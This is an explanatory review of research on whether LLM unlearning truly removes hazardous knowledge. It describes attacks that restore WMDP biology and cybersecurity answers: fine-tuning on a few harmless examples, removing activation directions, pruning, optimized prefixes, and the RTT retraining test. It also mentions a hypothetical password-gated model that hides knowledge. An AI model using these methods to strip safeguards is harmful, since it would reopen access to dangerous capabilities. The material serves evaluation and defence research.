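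With RMU, by contrast, relearning restored most of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but little of the quality of written answers. Multiple-choice accuracy on Zephyr-7B was 51.8% before unlearning, 30.9% after it, and 48.1% after relearning. The grade for written answers, which RMU had lowered from 5.92 to 1.89, rose only to 2.24, because the model mostly repeated a single token. An attacker who knew which layer RMU had corrupted could raise that grade to 4.84, but multiple-choice accuracy was then only 40.3%.

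### Why a related text can revive a fact

Hu and colleagues explain relearning through the way unlearning losses work. Methods such as gradient ascent add up a loss over every token of a forgotten text:

L(x) = (1/n)·Σ ℓ(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here x is a text of n tokens, and ℓ measures how well the model still predicts each token from the ones before it. Training makes each token less likely in its position, but it need not break the links between parts of the text, so a model that recovers the beginning may also recover the rest. Shankar and colleagues make a related point in their survey, that gradient ascent starts a new course of training rather than reversing the original one, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

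To test the explanation, Hu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B memorize lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly as a pair. They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Then they trained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so that it never saw "Mark". As "Anthony" became more likely again, "Mark" did too. How often the model recovered the pair depended on how strongly the two names were linked. After the longest relearning, it reproduced the pair in 100% of the tests when the pair had occurred seven times in the memorized data, 97% with five occurrences, 23% with three, and 0% with one.

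Relearning worked best with the text closest to the forgotten material. Lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, a list of female names did so in 20% of tests, and gibberish did so in 9%. These are toy data, but the WMDP results fit the same pattern.

### Ten harmless examples

In September 2024, Łucki, Wei and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Princeton University tested RMU against a wider set of attacks in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They counted unlearning as a failure if any method could recover a significant part of the accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that has little or no mutual information with the forgotten knowledge. In either case, the attacker cannot have supplied the knowledge. Li and colleagues had designed RMU for models that a company hosts, but Łucki, Wei and colleagues assumed full access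 to the model because they wanted to find out whether the knowledge had left the weights.

They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. One was the publicly released RMU model, and they trained the other two using multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini had written from the WMDP papers.

Łucki and colleagues used the refusal-trained model as the baseline. They trained it with DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes one of two answers to the same question more likely relative to the other. For hazardous questions, the preferred answer was one of 80 refusals and the rejected answer was the correct option. They reversed the preference for harmless biology questions so that the model would keep answering them.

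The remaining model used NPO (negative preference optimization), which works only with rejected answers. It minimizes the average of

(2/β)·log(1 + (π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y | x))<sup>β</sup>)

over the forget set. Here π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after question x, π<sub>0</sub>(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β controls the shape of the curve. As the answer becomes much less likely than it was originally, the ratio approaches zero, and so does the loss. The pressure to forget therefore fades, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing. Even so, plain NPO wrecked the model in pilot runs, so they added a term for its accuracy on harmless text.

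All three methods seemed to work. Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions before any protection, 29.9% after RMU, 29.5% after NPO and 27.9% after DPO. Łucki and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on ten examples from the harmless biology material that accompanies WMDP.

| Model | Biology score before attack | After ten harmless examples | Lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
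| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 31.7 of 34.5 points (92%) |
| DPO refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 29.1 of 36.5 points (80%) |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 23.2 of 34.9 points (66%) |

General ability, measured by MMLU, fell by less than two points. With 1,000 examples of the same kind, all three models recovered completely.

Ten examples cannot have taught the model this much. A gain of 31.7 points on 1,273 biology questions means about 400 more correct answers, so each example would have had to supply about 40 answers to specialized questions about dangerous biology. The collection excludes that material by design. One of its papers, for instance, is about drug treatment for a rare form of leukaemia. Low mutual information here means that knowing what such a paper contains tells you almost nothing about the test answers.

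The relevance of the examples also made little difference to the RMU model's score. Five examples from the forget set raised it to 62.4%, less than a point above the result with ten harmless ones. If the model had been learning biology from scratch, hazardous papers should have helped far more than harmless ones.

Learning the test format would not by itself explain the recovered scores, even for the NPO and DPO models, whose fine-tuning examples were multiple-choice questions. A model that has learned to answer with a letter still scores near 25% unless it can tell which option is correct. In October, Deeb and Roger ran a stricter control by retraining models on some forgotten facts and testing them on independent ones.

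People who don't have the weights can also carry out the attack through a company's fine-tuning service. A company that screens the examples its customers upload would have no reason to reject ten passages of ordinary biology. Li and colleagues propose running unlearning again after the customer's fine-tuning, which would be better protection than screening but cannot help with a model that people have downloaded.

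### Removing the direction that hides the answers

Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without changing any weights, by orthogonalization, which removes one direction from a model's activations. The idea came from Andy Arditi and colleagues, who had shown earlier in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations, and that a model stops refusing when that direction is removed.

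To find the corresponding direction for unlearning, the attacker runs the original model and the unlearned model on the same hazardous questions, averages the activations of each at a given layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result shows how unlearning has shifted the activations. Let r be that difference, scaled to length 1. While the unlearned model runs, the attacker replaces each activation vector h by

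h′ = h − (h · r)·r

The product h · r measures how far h points along r, so the subtraction removes only that part of h. For example, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4).

RMU is an easy target for this because its training objective pushes the activations on all hazardous text towards one vector. Łucki and colleagues found that, on one test question, the activations of nearly all tokens after the first hazardous-looking word pointed in much the same direction, which did not happen in the original model. The trigger was also imprecise. When they asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then started to misspell words, and ended in nonsense, because each mildly hazardous word in the answer added to the disturbance.

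With the direction removed at every layer, the RMU model scored 64.7% on the biology questions, slightly above the original model's 64.4%, and its MMLU score stayed at 57.3%. In July, Arditi and Chughtai had reported a simpler version in the LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, reaching 54.2% by removing the same direction at all layers. Łucki and colleagues computed a separate direction for each layer, which accounts for much of the improvement.

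The attacker uses the original model's activations to find each direction, but the recovered knowledge could not have come from them, because a direction is a single average over many questions and could not carry the answers to more than a thousand different ones. Łucki and colleagues also repeated the attack without the original model, by comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous and harmless text. The RMU model then scored 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on the harmless text, which is still most of the way back to its score before unlearning. It lost three or four points on MMLU.

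The structure of RMU supports the same conclusion. It trains only a few early layers, three of the 32 in Zephyr-7B, and removing the direction at those three was enough to recover everything. The other 29 layers keep their original weights, so any facts they encoded are still there, and only the input they receive from the early layers is scrambled.

NPO and DPO resisted orthogonalization better, scoring 45.1% and 50.7% after the attack. Removing the direction at any one layer gave scores of at most about 38%, which suggests that these methods change the model in many places. The attack also damaged these models more. NPO's MMLU score dropped from 52.1% to 45.6%, and when Łucki and colleagues attacked an NPO model that had unlearned cybersecurity, its MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing.

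### Pruning and optimized prefixes

Pruning, which here meant deleting a small share of the weights, raised the RMU model's score to 54.0%. Adding a computer-optimized prefix to each question raised it to 53.9%. Pruning and the prefix raised the NPO model's score to 40.4% and 46.0%, and the DPO model's to 50.4% and 49.0%.

Li and colleagues had reported that the automated attack GCG failed against their method, RMU, after thousands of steps. Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to the way RMU disturbs activations and found prefixes that worked across the benchmark after optimizing them on only six questions. They warn that noise in the activations easily disrupts standard GCG, so unlearning methods that add noise can look safer than they are.

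An attacker needs the weights to find such a prefix but not to use it. Anyone could paste it into a hosted copy of the same model, which is the situation RMU was meant for. Simpler tricks failed, though. Łucki and colleagues paraphrased questions, translated them into less common languages and added harmful examples to the prompt, but none of these improved the answers much. When they started the model off with part of a correct answer, it fell back into gibberish. RMU therefore gave some protection against casual users who could only type prompts.

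The cybersecurity results follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Zephyr-7B scored 42.6% before RMU and 27.7% after. Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples, orthogonalization and pruning each brought the score back to between 41.6% and 41.8%, while the optimized prefix reached only 35.3%. Łucki and colleagues treat these figures with more caution because the original model did not score far above chance.

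### Reading answers from the middle layers

One of the attacks, the logit lens, did not work on RMU. A language model normally converts only the activations of its last layer into scores for the next token. With the logit lens, a researcher applies the same conversion to the activations of an earlier layer and checks which of the letters A, B, C and D scores highest. If unlearning changed only the last steps before the answer, the correct letter might still score highest at a middle layer.

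In the original Zephyr-7B, correct answers become readable at about layer 19. After RMU, even the best layer gave only 31.8%, compared with 29.9% from ordinary questioning. This difference means little, because Łucki and colleagues report the best layer, and the highest of some 30 noisy scores will usually be a little above the average. NPO's best layer gave 38.6%, and DPO's gave 48.2% (56% in the paper's running text). DPO's refusal training mainly changed the model's final output and left a good part of the answers readable inside the model.

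This agrees with Li and colleagues' own test, in which linear probes found almost nothing in the activations of a model treated with the related method CUT. By contrast, Łucki and colleagues recount that Lynch and colleagues had earlier probed a model treated with an older unlearning method, meant to make it forget Harry Potter, and extracted knowledge at about the same rate as from the original model.

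The difference probably arises because RMU scrambles the activations, while a method that mostly changes the model's output can leave them readable. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that the knowledge is still there, but a failed probe is weak evidence that the weights have lost it. The same RMU weights gave 31.8% under the logit lens and 64.7% under orthogonalization.

### Unlearning compared with refusal training

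Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are not fundamentally different from refusal training, and that both mostly obscure knowledge. They base this on the two having similar weaknesses. Models trained either way depend on particular directions in the activations and on small sets of weights (0.9% for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO). Harmless fine-tuning and optimized prefixes undo both kinds of training.

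If the knowledge is still present, unlearning loses the advantage over refusal training that Li and colleagues had claimed for it, and the two methods differ only in how hard the knowledge is to reach. RMU was easier to undo than DPO in every test except the logit lens. In the test with ten harmless examples, the RMU model regained 92% of its lost accuracy and the DPO model regained 80%. However, RMU lowered the MMLU score by only one point, while DPO lowered it by 8.4 points. The DPO model had learned to refuse questions on one subject in one format, so the comparison does not show how well a commercial model's refusals would hold up.

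The phrase "not different" is also a little too strong for NPO. The NPO model regained less accuracy than the RMU and DPO models under fine-tuning, orthogonalization, pruning and the optimized prefixes, although the logit lens recovered more knowledge from it than from the RMU model. Łucki and colleagues see the smaller recovery as a sign of deeper unlearning, and suggest that methods based on gradient ascent may be better at truly removing knowledge than methods that add noise.

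Some of NPO's resistance may reflect general damage to the model, since NPO also lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1%. A model that has lost six points on MMLU will probably not return to its old biology score after ten examples, whether or not it still has the hazardous facts. The depth of the unlearning was also limited, since training on 1,000 harmless examples restored the biology score completely, which would be hard to explain if the facts had been gone. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, where NPO changed the model only through a low-rank correction, relearning undid NPO about as easily as it undid gradient ascent.

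All of these figures measure whether the model picks the right multiple-choice answer. Łucki and colleagues found that some prefixes got the RMU model to converse normally about WMDP questions but its answers were often wrong, so a recovered score doesn't mean the model is a useful assistant.

### Shared topic or shared sentence structure

Hu and colleagues had found that relearning worked better when the text was closer to the forgotten material, and most researchers took closeness to mean a shared topic. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu and a partly different group of coauthors, supported this view. It sorted relearning texts into high, medium and low relevance and found that more relevant texts led to greater recovery.

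Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute that explanation. They point out that BLUR's collections differed in size and that the models trained for one pass through each, so larger collections meant more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during relearning, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. When they gave every collection the same number of steps and recorded the best score reached during relearning, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, filler text in mock Latin did about as well as text about Harry Potter.

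They then separated topic from form using TOFU's invented authors. The target was the full names of ten authors whom Llama-2-7B-chat had unlearned, and the questions all had much the same form: "What is the full name of the author born in …?" One relearning set asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote. It shared the topic and even contained the names. The other set asked for the full names of different authors, so it shared only the form of the question. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences as

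Sim(s, t) = 1 − d(s, t) / max(|s|, |t|)

where d(s, t) is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns s into t, and |s| and |t| are the lengths. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the set with the same form and 0.23 for the set with the same topic.

The relearning set with the same form revived the names more effectively under all three unlearning methods they tried, gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, questions about the same authors never brought a name back, while name questions about other authors did within a few steps. Their control was stronger than those of 2024. They applied both relearning sets to a model that had never been trained on the ten authors, which is the formal ideal of unlearning, and it never produced a target name.

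Yoon and colleagues attribute the result to unlearning having suppressed stock phrases more than the names it was meant to remove. In an answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", only the name needs to be forgotten, while the rest is stock wording that recurs in many answers. As unlearning proceeded, the model's prediction error grew faster on the stock phrases than on the names. The model had mostly forgotten how to begin the sentence, so any text that teaches it the stock phrases again also brings back the names. Hu and colleagues saw something similar with "Anthony Mark", where recovering the beginning of a sequence was enough to bring back the rest.

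It also gives a possible reason why ten harmless examples raised the NPO and DPO models' scores so much. Łucki and colleagues had trained those models on multiple-choice questions with the same fixed layout as the harmless examples. The shared layout can't fully explain the recovery, because the RMU model was trained on ordinary passages instead and recovered even more.

Form does not explain all of the 2024 results either. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, German text on the same topic as the forgotten papers revived WMDP answers nearly as well as the English text did, though it shared hardly any wording or sentence structure with the papers. Gibberish had no effect. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so form has a stronger influence there than it would for a collection of research papers. The reanalysis of BLUR is also less clear for WMDP, because the more relevant texts were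 slightly closer in form to the forgotten material (0.22 for high relevance, 0.21 for medium and 0.18 for low). Relevance and form therefore predict nearly the same order.

The finding still creates a problem for companies that sell fine-tuning. They can screen uploaded examples for forbidden topics, but Yoon and colleagues note that examples which resemble the forgotten data only in form look harmless, and that rejecting them would turn away honest customers. They propose rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the model cannot lower its performance just by forgetting a stock phrase. On TOFU this stopped the names from returning after 50 steps of gradient ascent. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which did less damage. Its average score on the authors it was supposed to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 when the forget set kept its original wording.

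## October 2024: a test that separates hidden facts from removed ones

Hu et al. and Łucki et al. had restored unlearned knowledge by training models on text that seemed unable to teach it. Their conclusions depended on judging what each text could teach. In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published a test whose facts are chosen to control for what the training text could teach. Deeb was at Harvard University, and Roger did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

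### Still there or taught again

Retraining a model on the facts it unlearned may teach them again. Some researchers try to rule this out by measuring relearning time, the number of training steps before accuracy returns. A quick return suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights. But judging whether a return is quick requires comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, and pretraining such a model costs too much. A defence that slows fine-tuning, as RepNoise aims to, would also lengthen the relearning time without necessarily removing any knowledge.

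Deeb and Roger also saw problems with the other tests in use. Nobody can try every jailbreak, so a model that resists some may still fail against others. Linear probes check for information in a model's activations and can miss information stored in its weights, as happened with RMU. Membership inference, a technique from privacy research, estimates whether a particular document was in the training data, but a model may have learned the same fact from other documents.

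### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed if the model's final weights do not depend on what the fact was. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose a developer trains one model on documents that give this date and another on the same documents with the date changed to 1949, then makes both models unlearn the date. If unlearning has removed the fact, nobody can tell from the final weights which date a model was trained on. The weights may still differ because training involves chance, but not in a way that depends on the date.

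In symbols, unlearning has fully removed the answer to a question if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the weights after the original training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the answer, treated as a random quantity. I is mutual information, here between the weights and the answer.

If a question has two equally likely years as answers, the correct answer carries one bit of information. A model that always picks the wrong year scores 0%, but its weights still contain the whole bit, because an attacker can get the right year by choosing the other one. Accuracy can therefore be very low while the mutual information between the weights and the answer is at its maximum.

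The definition is stricter in one way than the usual ideal, since a model retrained without the forget set would fail it if another document had taught it the date. It applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. For example, a rough idea of what the World Health Organization is would rule out a founding date a million years ago, but not 1949. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing knowledge does not by itself guarantee that an attacker will need long to teach it to the model again.

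### Training on some facts and testing on others

Measuring this mutual information directly would mean training many models in worlds with different answers. Deeb and Roger estimate it by means of an attack they call retraining on T, or RTT:

1. The developer chooses facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that someone who knew all but one of them, and everything else in the training data, could not realistically guess the last.
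2. The developer divides the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and makes the model unlearn both.
3. The attacker receives the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and fine-tunes the model on T.
4. The attacker tests the model on V, which was not part of this fine-tuning.

For example, T might contain the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975), and V the year the arcade game Pac-Man came out (1980). Training a model on the first fact cannot teach it the second. But the developer has applied the same unlearning to both, and if that only taught the model to give bad answers about dates, training on T can reverse the effect and bring back the Pac-Man date too.

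The developer's task is to find the best unlearning method U*:

U* = argmin<sub>U</sub> max<sub>Attack</sub> E<sub>(T,V)</sub>[Accuracy<sub>V</sub>(Attack<sub>T</sub>(U<sub>T∪V</sub>(θ)))]

U<sub>T∪V</sub>(θ) is the model after unlearning both sets, and Attack<sub>T</sub> is an attack on that model that uses T. Accuracy<sub>V</sub> is the attacked model's score on V, and E<sub>(T,V)</sub> averages that score over random splits. The attacker chooses the attack that maximizes this average, and the developer chooses the unlearning method that minimizes that maximum. RTT is only one possible attack, so its score is a lower bound on what the best attacker could recover.

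### The recovery rate and its floor

Deeb and Roger summarize the result as a ratio:

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT) / (accuracy on V of the original model after RTT)

The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the questions could help any model a little. In a hypothetical example, the original model scores 80% on V after RTT. Unlearning lowers the score to 30%, and RTT raises it to 72%. The recovery rate is then 72/80, or 90%.

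This ratio cannot fall near zero on questions with four options. A model that has lost every fact still scores about 25% by guessing, which here gives a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. If the original model scored only 50%, the lowest likely rate would be 50%. Deeb and Roger do not correct for this, but subtracting the guessing score from both accuracies does it:

Corrected recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after RTT − 25%) / (accuracy of the original model after RTT − 25%)

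The table applies both formulas to three invented results, always with 80% for the original model.

| Accuracy on V after RTT (invented) | Recovery rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 90% | 85% |
| 44% | 55% | 35% |
| 25% | 31% | 0% |

The correction makes little difference when recovery is high and a great deal when it is low.

Some later work uses RTT but reports a difference instead of a ratio. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) both subtract the accuracy before RTT from the accuracy after it. The difference is zero when RTT recovers nothing, but it is also close to zero when unlearning never lowered the score. In one comparison by Xiao and colleagues, RTT raised one model's score from 31.7% to 33.7% and another's from 25.9% to 30.9%. The first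 model has the smaller difference, although it gave more correct answers after the attack.

### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and built four sets of facts.

| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them | Data it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Academic questions, in categories that have little in common | Pretraining | Other MMLU categories |
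| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and birth years | Fine-tuning | Some MMLU categories |

They could not use WMDP as it was because some of its questions rely on the same piece of information and others test a skill instead of a fact. They filtered it aggressively, keeping 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Most of the removed questions would have been fine to keep, but they preferred to remove too many rather than too few.

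In each dataset they used 628 facts as T and 157 as V. They ran the test twice with different choices of V and averaged the scores. The averages have a margin of error of up to about 5.5 points. For each run they tried several learning rates and kept the best result, as an attacker would.

They tested three unlearning methods. The first was RMU, and the second was gradient difference, the simplest form of the double objective for the forget and retain sets. The third turned every incorrect option of a question into a sentence and trained the model on it as if it were true. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain data fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

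Unlearning used ordinary sentences, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975." RTT and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so a model could not do well by forgetting the facts in only one format.

### At least 88% of the accuracy came back

RMU and gradient difference clearly lowered accuracy, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. RTT then brought accuracy close to its original level. On the three datasets of pretrained knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Correcting for chance doesn't change this result much. If the original model scored 70% (an invented figure), a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, and the corrected recovery rate would be 81%.

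The limit on damage to the retain data might have held the methods back, so Deeb and Roger also tried stronger unlearning. On the Years dataset, they applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on the retain data fell to 25%, no better than guessing. After RTT, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high. They also ran RTT on the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU and released, which regained most of its lost accuracy.

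Roger still thinks that false facts could work if developers taught them more carefully. In a LessWrong post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), he suggests altering whole documents on a subject so that the model can no longer tell which of its beliefs are true. He concedes that honest users would receive the fabricated information too.

### Facts that stayed forgotten

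The random birthdays gave Deeb and Roger a control that the other datasets could not. A model can't work out the random birth year assigned to a name like Aidan Li from other people's birthdays. To confirm this, they ran RTT on a model that had never seen the dataset. Its best score on V was 31.2%, or 49 correct answers out of 157, where guessing would give about 39. Because this was the best result they could get, a little luck probably accounts for the difference, and training on T did not teach the model the answers in V.

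They couldn't do the same for the Years, MMLU and WMDP datasets, because any capable model has already learned much of their content in pretraining. Independence in those datasets depends on how well the questions were chosen and filtered.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about the fictional writers in the TOFU benchmark. The model had never learned anything about these people, because TOFU was published after its release, yet its accuracy on other questions from the same collection rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns in the benchmark. In Hu and colleagues' control experiment, the same model could not write any of the missing book titles after training on related TOFU text. Picking up clues to the correct option may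 be easier than producing a title from nothing. A tester who uses such multiple-choice questions for RTT could mistake new learning for recovery.

The birthdays were also the exception to the main result. RTT recovered most of them after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Since no model can score above 100%, a rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35% on V and a corrected rate of at most about 13%. These two methods seem to have removed most of the birthday information.

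Deeb and Roger had first reported the opposite, that RTT recovered the information. In the original dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger corrected the data and repeated the experiments. The results for the other three datasets did not change.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse. A commenter on Roger's post suggested another possible reason, which is that random birthdays are easy to remove because the model has to memorize each one in isolation. The reply was that exact dates of historical events are also quite isolated, and RTT recovered them about as well as it recovered WMDP and MMLU facts. The birthdays alone can't show which explanation is right, because they were both invented and learned by fine-tuning.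 Mixing invented facts into the pretraining data could separate the two explanations.

Work on models that process both images and text has taken up the same question. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) argues that invented facts are less entangled with the rest of a model's knowledge, so an unlearning method may only have to undo the fine-tuning. It compares real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. *PULSE* (2025), a set of tests for such models, points out that widely used benchmarks, including TOFU, cover only knowledge from fine-tuning. A method that does well on them may do much worse on hazardous knowledge from pretraining. For this reason, Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning on pretrained facts. But fine-tuned facts are not always easy to remove, as the return of the TOFU book titles showed.

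### Hiding facts on purpose

Deeb and Roger also checked whether RTT finds knowledge that is known to be in the weights. They worried that it might work only when a model hides a whole category, such as all birthdays. If a model hid only certain people's birthdays, retraining on some of those birthdays might leave the rest hidden.

To build such a model, they fine-tuned only the first half of the layers on random birthdays, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to distinguish between people. Unlearning did not change the layers that had learned the birthdays, so the weights still contained those facts.

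After many attempts at unlearning, Deeb and Roger had a model that scored 35% on the birthdays it should forget and 82% on those it should keep. RTT quickly raised the 35% to 83%, about the same as the score on the birthdays to keep. RTT can thus uncover facts that were hidden one by one, at least in this artificial case. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result carries over to more natural examples.

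RTT works by fine-tuning, so a defence that obstructs fine-tuning could make hidden knowledge look removed. The paper tested this on a model from the developers of RepNoise. It split the harmful data used in the model's defence training into subsets that shared little information, then ran RTT with a wider search over learning rates and training lengths than before. The best accuracy matched the accuracy from fine-tuning the original model. The paper did not run the test on TAR because TAR was already known to be weak against low-rank fine-tuning. A low RTT score is therefore weak evidence that knowledge was removed unless the tester has searched widely over settings.

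### Why the other facts come back

Deeb and Roger show that the facts in V return after training on T but do not explain in detail what unlearning had changed. Sondej and Yang (2025) offer an explanation in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the fact, but also by losing its understanding of the word "capital" or of the kind of word that should follow "is". When they made a model unlearn this sentence, it also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly by their measure. On this account, most of the drop in accuracy comes from damage to general abilities that many facts share. Training on T repairs those abilities because T needs them too, which makes the facts in V accessible again.

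Their evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same kind of attack. The attack did not undo the unlearning from the early part of a run, when the model's error on the retain data had risen by less than 0.1%, but it largely undid what came later, when general damage had set in. Sondej and Yang think this explains the poor results of 2024, since Deeb and Roger had allowed a 5% loss on the retain data. (The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Deeb and Roger limited the fall in accuracy, not the rise in prediction error.) Stopping the older methods sooner would not have solved the problem, because none lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point when Sondej and Yang held them to a limit of 0.1%.

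Their own method, CIR, finds the directions in a model's activations that are common to many texts and leaves them out when calculating each weight update. What remains is more specific to the fact in question. Xiao and colleagues added a related step to the unlearning loss and ran RTT on Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares RMU with their most robust combination, which also uses CIR. All figures are multiple-choice accuracy on V, except in the first column, which gives the original model's accuracy without any attack.

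| Dataset | Original model | RMU, before and after RTT | New combination, before and after RTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

RMU failed again in much the same way as in 2024. With the new combination, accuracy stayed much closer to the 25% expected from guessing, and the knowledge tested came from pretraining. The new combination also lowered MMLU scores far less than RMU did. The original model scored 65.1%, models treated with the new combination scored 63.8% to 64.7%, and models treated with RMU scored 45.5% to 56.8%.

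These results suggest that a method can pass RTT on pretrained facts, but they need repeating because Xiao and colleagues tested their own method and used small question sets. For WMDP, they followed the filtering of Sondej and Yang, who reported results on 112 biology questions and held back a fifth of the data for the final score, which would leave roughly 22 questions.

### What a low RTT score leaves open

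High accuracy on V shows that knowledge remains in the weights, as long as T and V are independent. Low accuracy does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because if unlearning hid each fact separately, for example in different layers, training on T might uncover nothing about V. A comment under Roger's post describes a more troubling case, a model that resists fine-tuning and reveals hazardous knowledge only when the prompt contains a password. RTT would find none of this knowledge, even though all of it would still be in the weights. Such a model would need an effective defence against fine-tuning, and the commenter did not think one existed.

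Another commenter thought RTT might be too strict. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model could leave a recognizable gap, which a little training on related text might let the model fill. The reply was that developers could not rely on such a gap, because an attacker might fill it too. For example, replacing every fact with its opposite would leave an obvious pattern that an attacker could reverse.

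Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removal. But they think the difficulty of reaching hidden knowledge is hard to measure, and testers have tended to overestimate it. RTT also takes more work than running a benchmark, because each test requires fine-tuning with many settings.

The need for independent facts limits the test most. A developer can list separate dates or names, but skills depend on many connected pieces of knowledge. It would be hard to divide the ability to write code into a T and a V such that practising one did not improve the other. Roger's post suggests developers could still remove some of the facts a skill depends on, such as the syntax of a programming language. A commenter replied that models may store memorized facts and learned skills differently, so what works for one may fail for the other. Some of the questions that Deeb and Roger dropped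 from WMDP ask a model to work out what unfamiliar code will return, and their results do not cover abilities of that kind.

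## December 2024: tamper-resistant safeguards tested again

Deeb and Roger had run their test on one RepNoise model but not on TAR. In December 2024 a group at Princeton University and Google examined both defences more closely. The final version of their paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), reports that modest changes to the original tests broke both defences.

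Some of the group had worked on similar problems before. Nicholas Carlini had defeated ten detectors of manipulated images in 2017, and Boyi Wei had taken part in the September attacks on RMU. In 2023, Peter Henderson and others had proposed a defense called "self-destructing models", which used meta-learning to make a small language model hard to fine-tune for harmful tasks. TAR later built on that idea.

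### Keeping to the original claims

Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR because both papers clearly specify the attacker and what would count as failure. The researchers treat tamper resistance as a security problem, so a defence must withstand the most capable attacker it is claimed to stop. A defence that only keeps ordinary users from accidentally removing a safeguard may still be useful, but the RepNoise and TAR papers claimed more.

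They compare such claims to the ratings of safes. One rating certifies that a safe resists an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks. Similarly, a model developer may claim protection against a limited kind of attack, but testers should then search thoroughly within those limits.

The re-test therefore used only fine-tuning, the one form of tampering that both papers cover. It left out pruning and the removal of directions from the activations, which had worked well on RMU. For RepNoise, the group mostly kept to the learning rates and amounts of data that Rosati and colleagues had said the defence could handle.

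They tested the models that the developers had released. For RepNoise this was a version of Llama-2-7B-chat, again measured by a classifier's harmfulness score from 0 to 1. For TAR it was Llama-3-8B-Instruct with protection against biology questions, measured by accuracy on the biology part of WMDP. They did not test TAR's version for refusals, because Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only a marginal benefit for it. TAR's developers released two versions of the biology model, TAR-Bio-v1 and a corrected TAR-Bio-v2, and the results below are for the corrected model unless stated otherwise.

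### Five runs instead of one

Fine-tuning results depend partly on chance because the training program normally shuffles the examples, in an order set by a number called the random seed. Rosati and colleagues had turned shuffling off in their code, and their models always chose the most likely next token, so each attack gave the same result every time. The published score for each attack was therefore only one of the possible results, and nobody had measured how much they varied.

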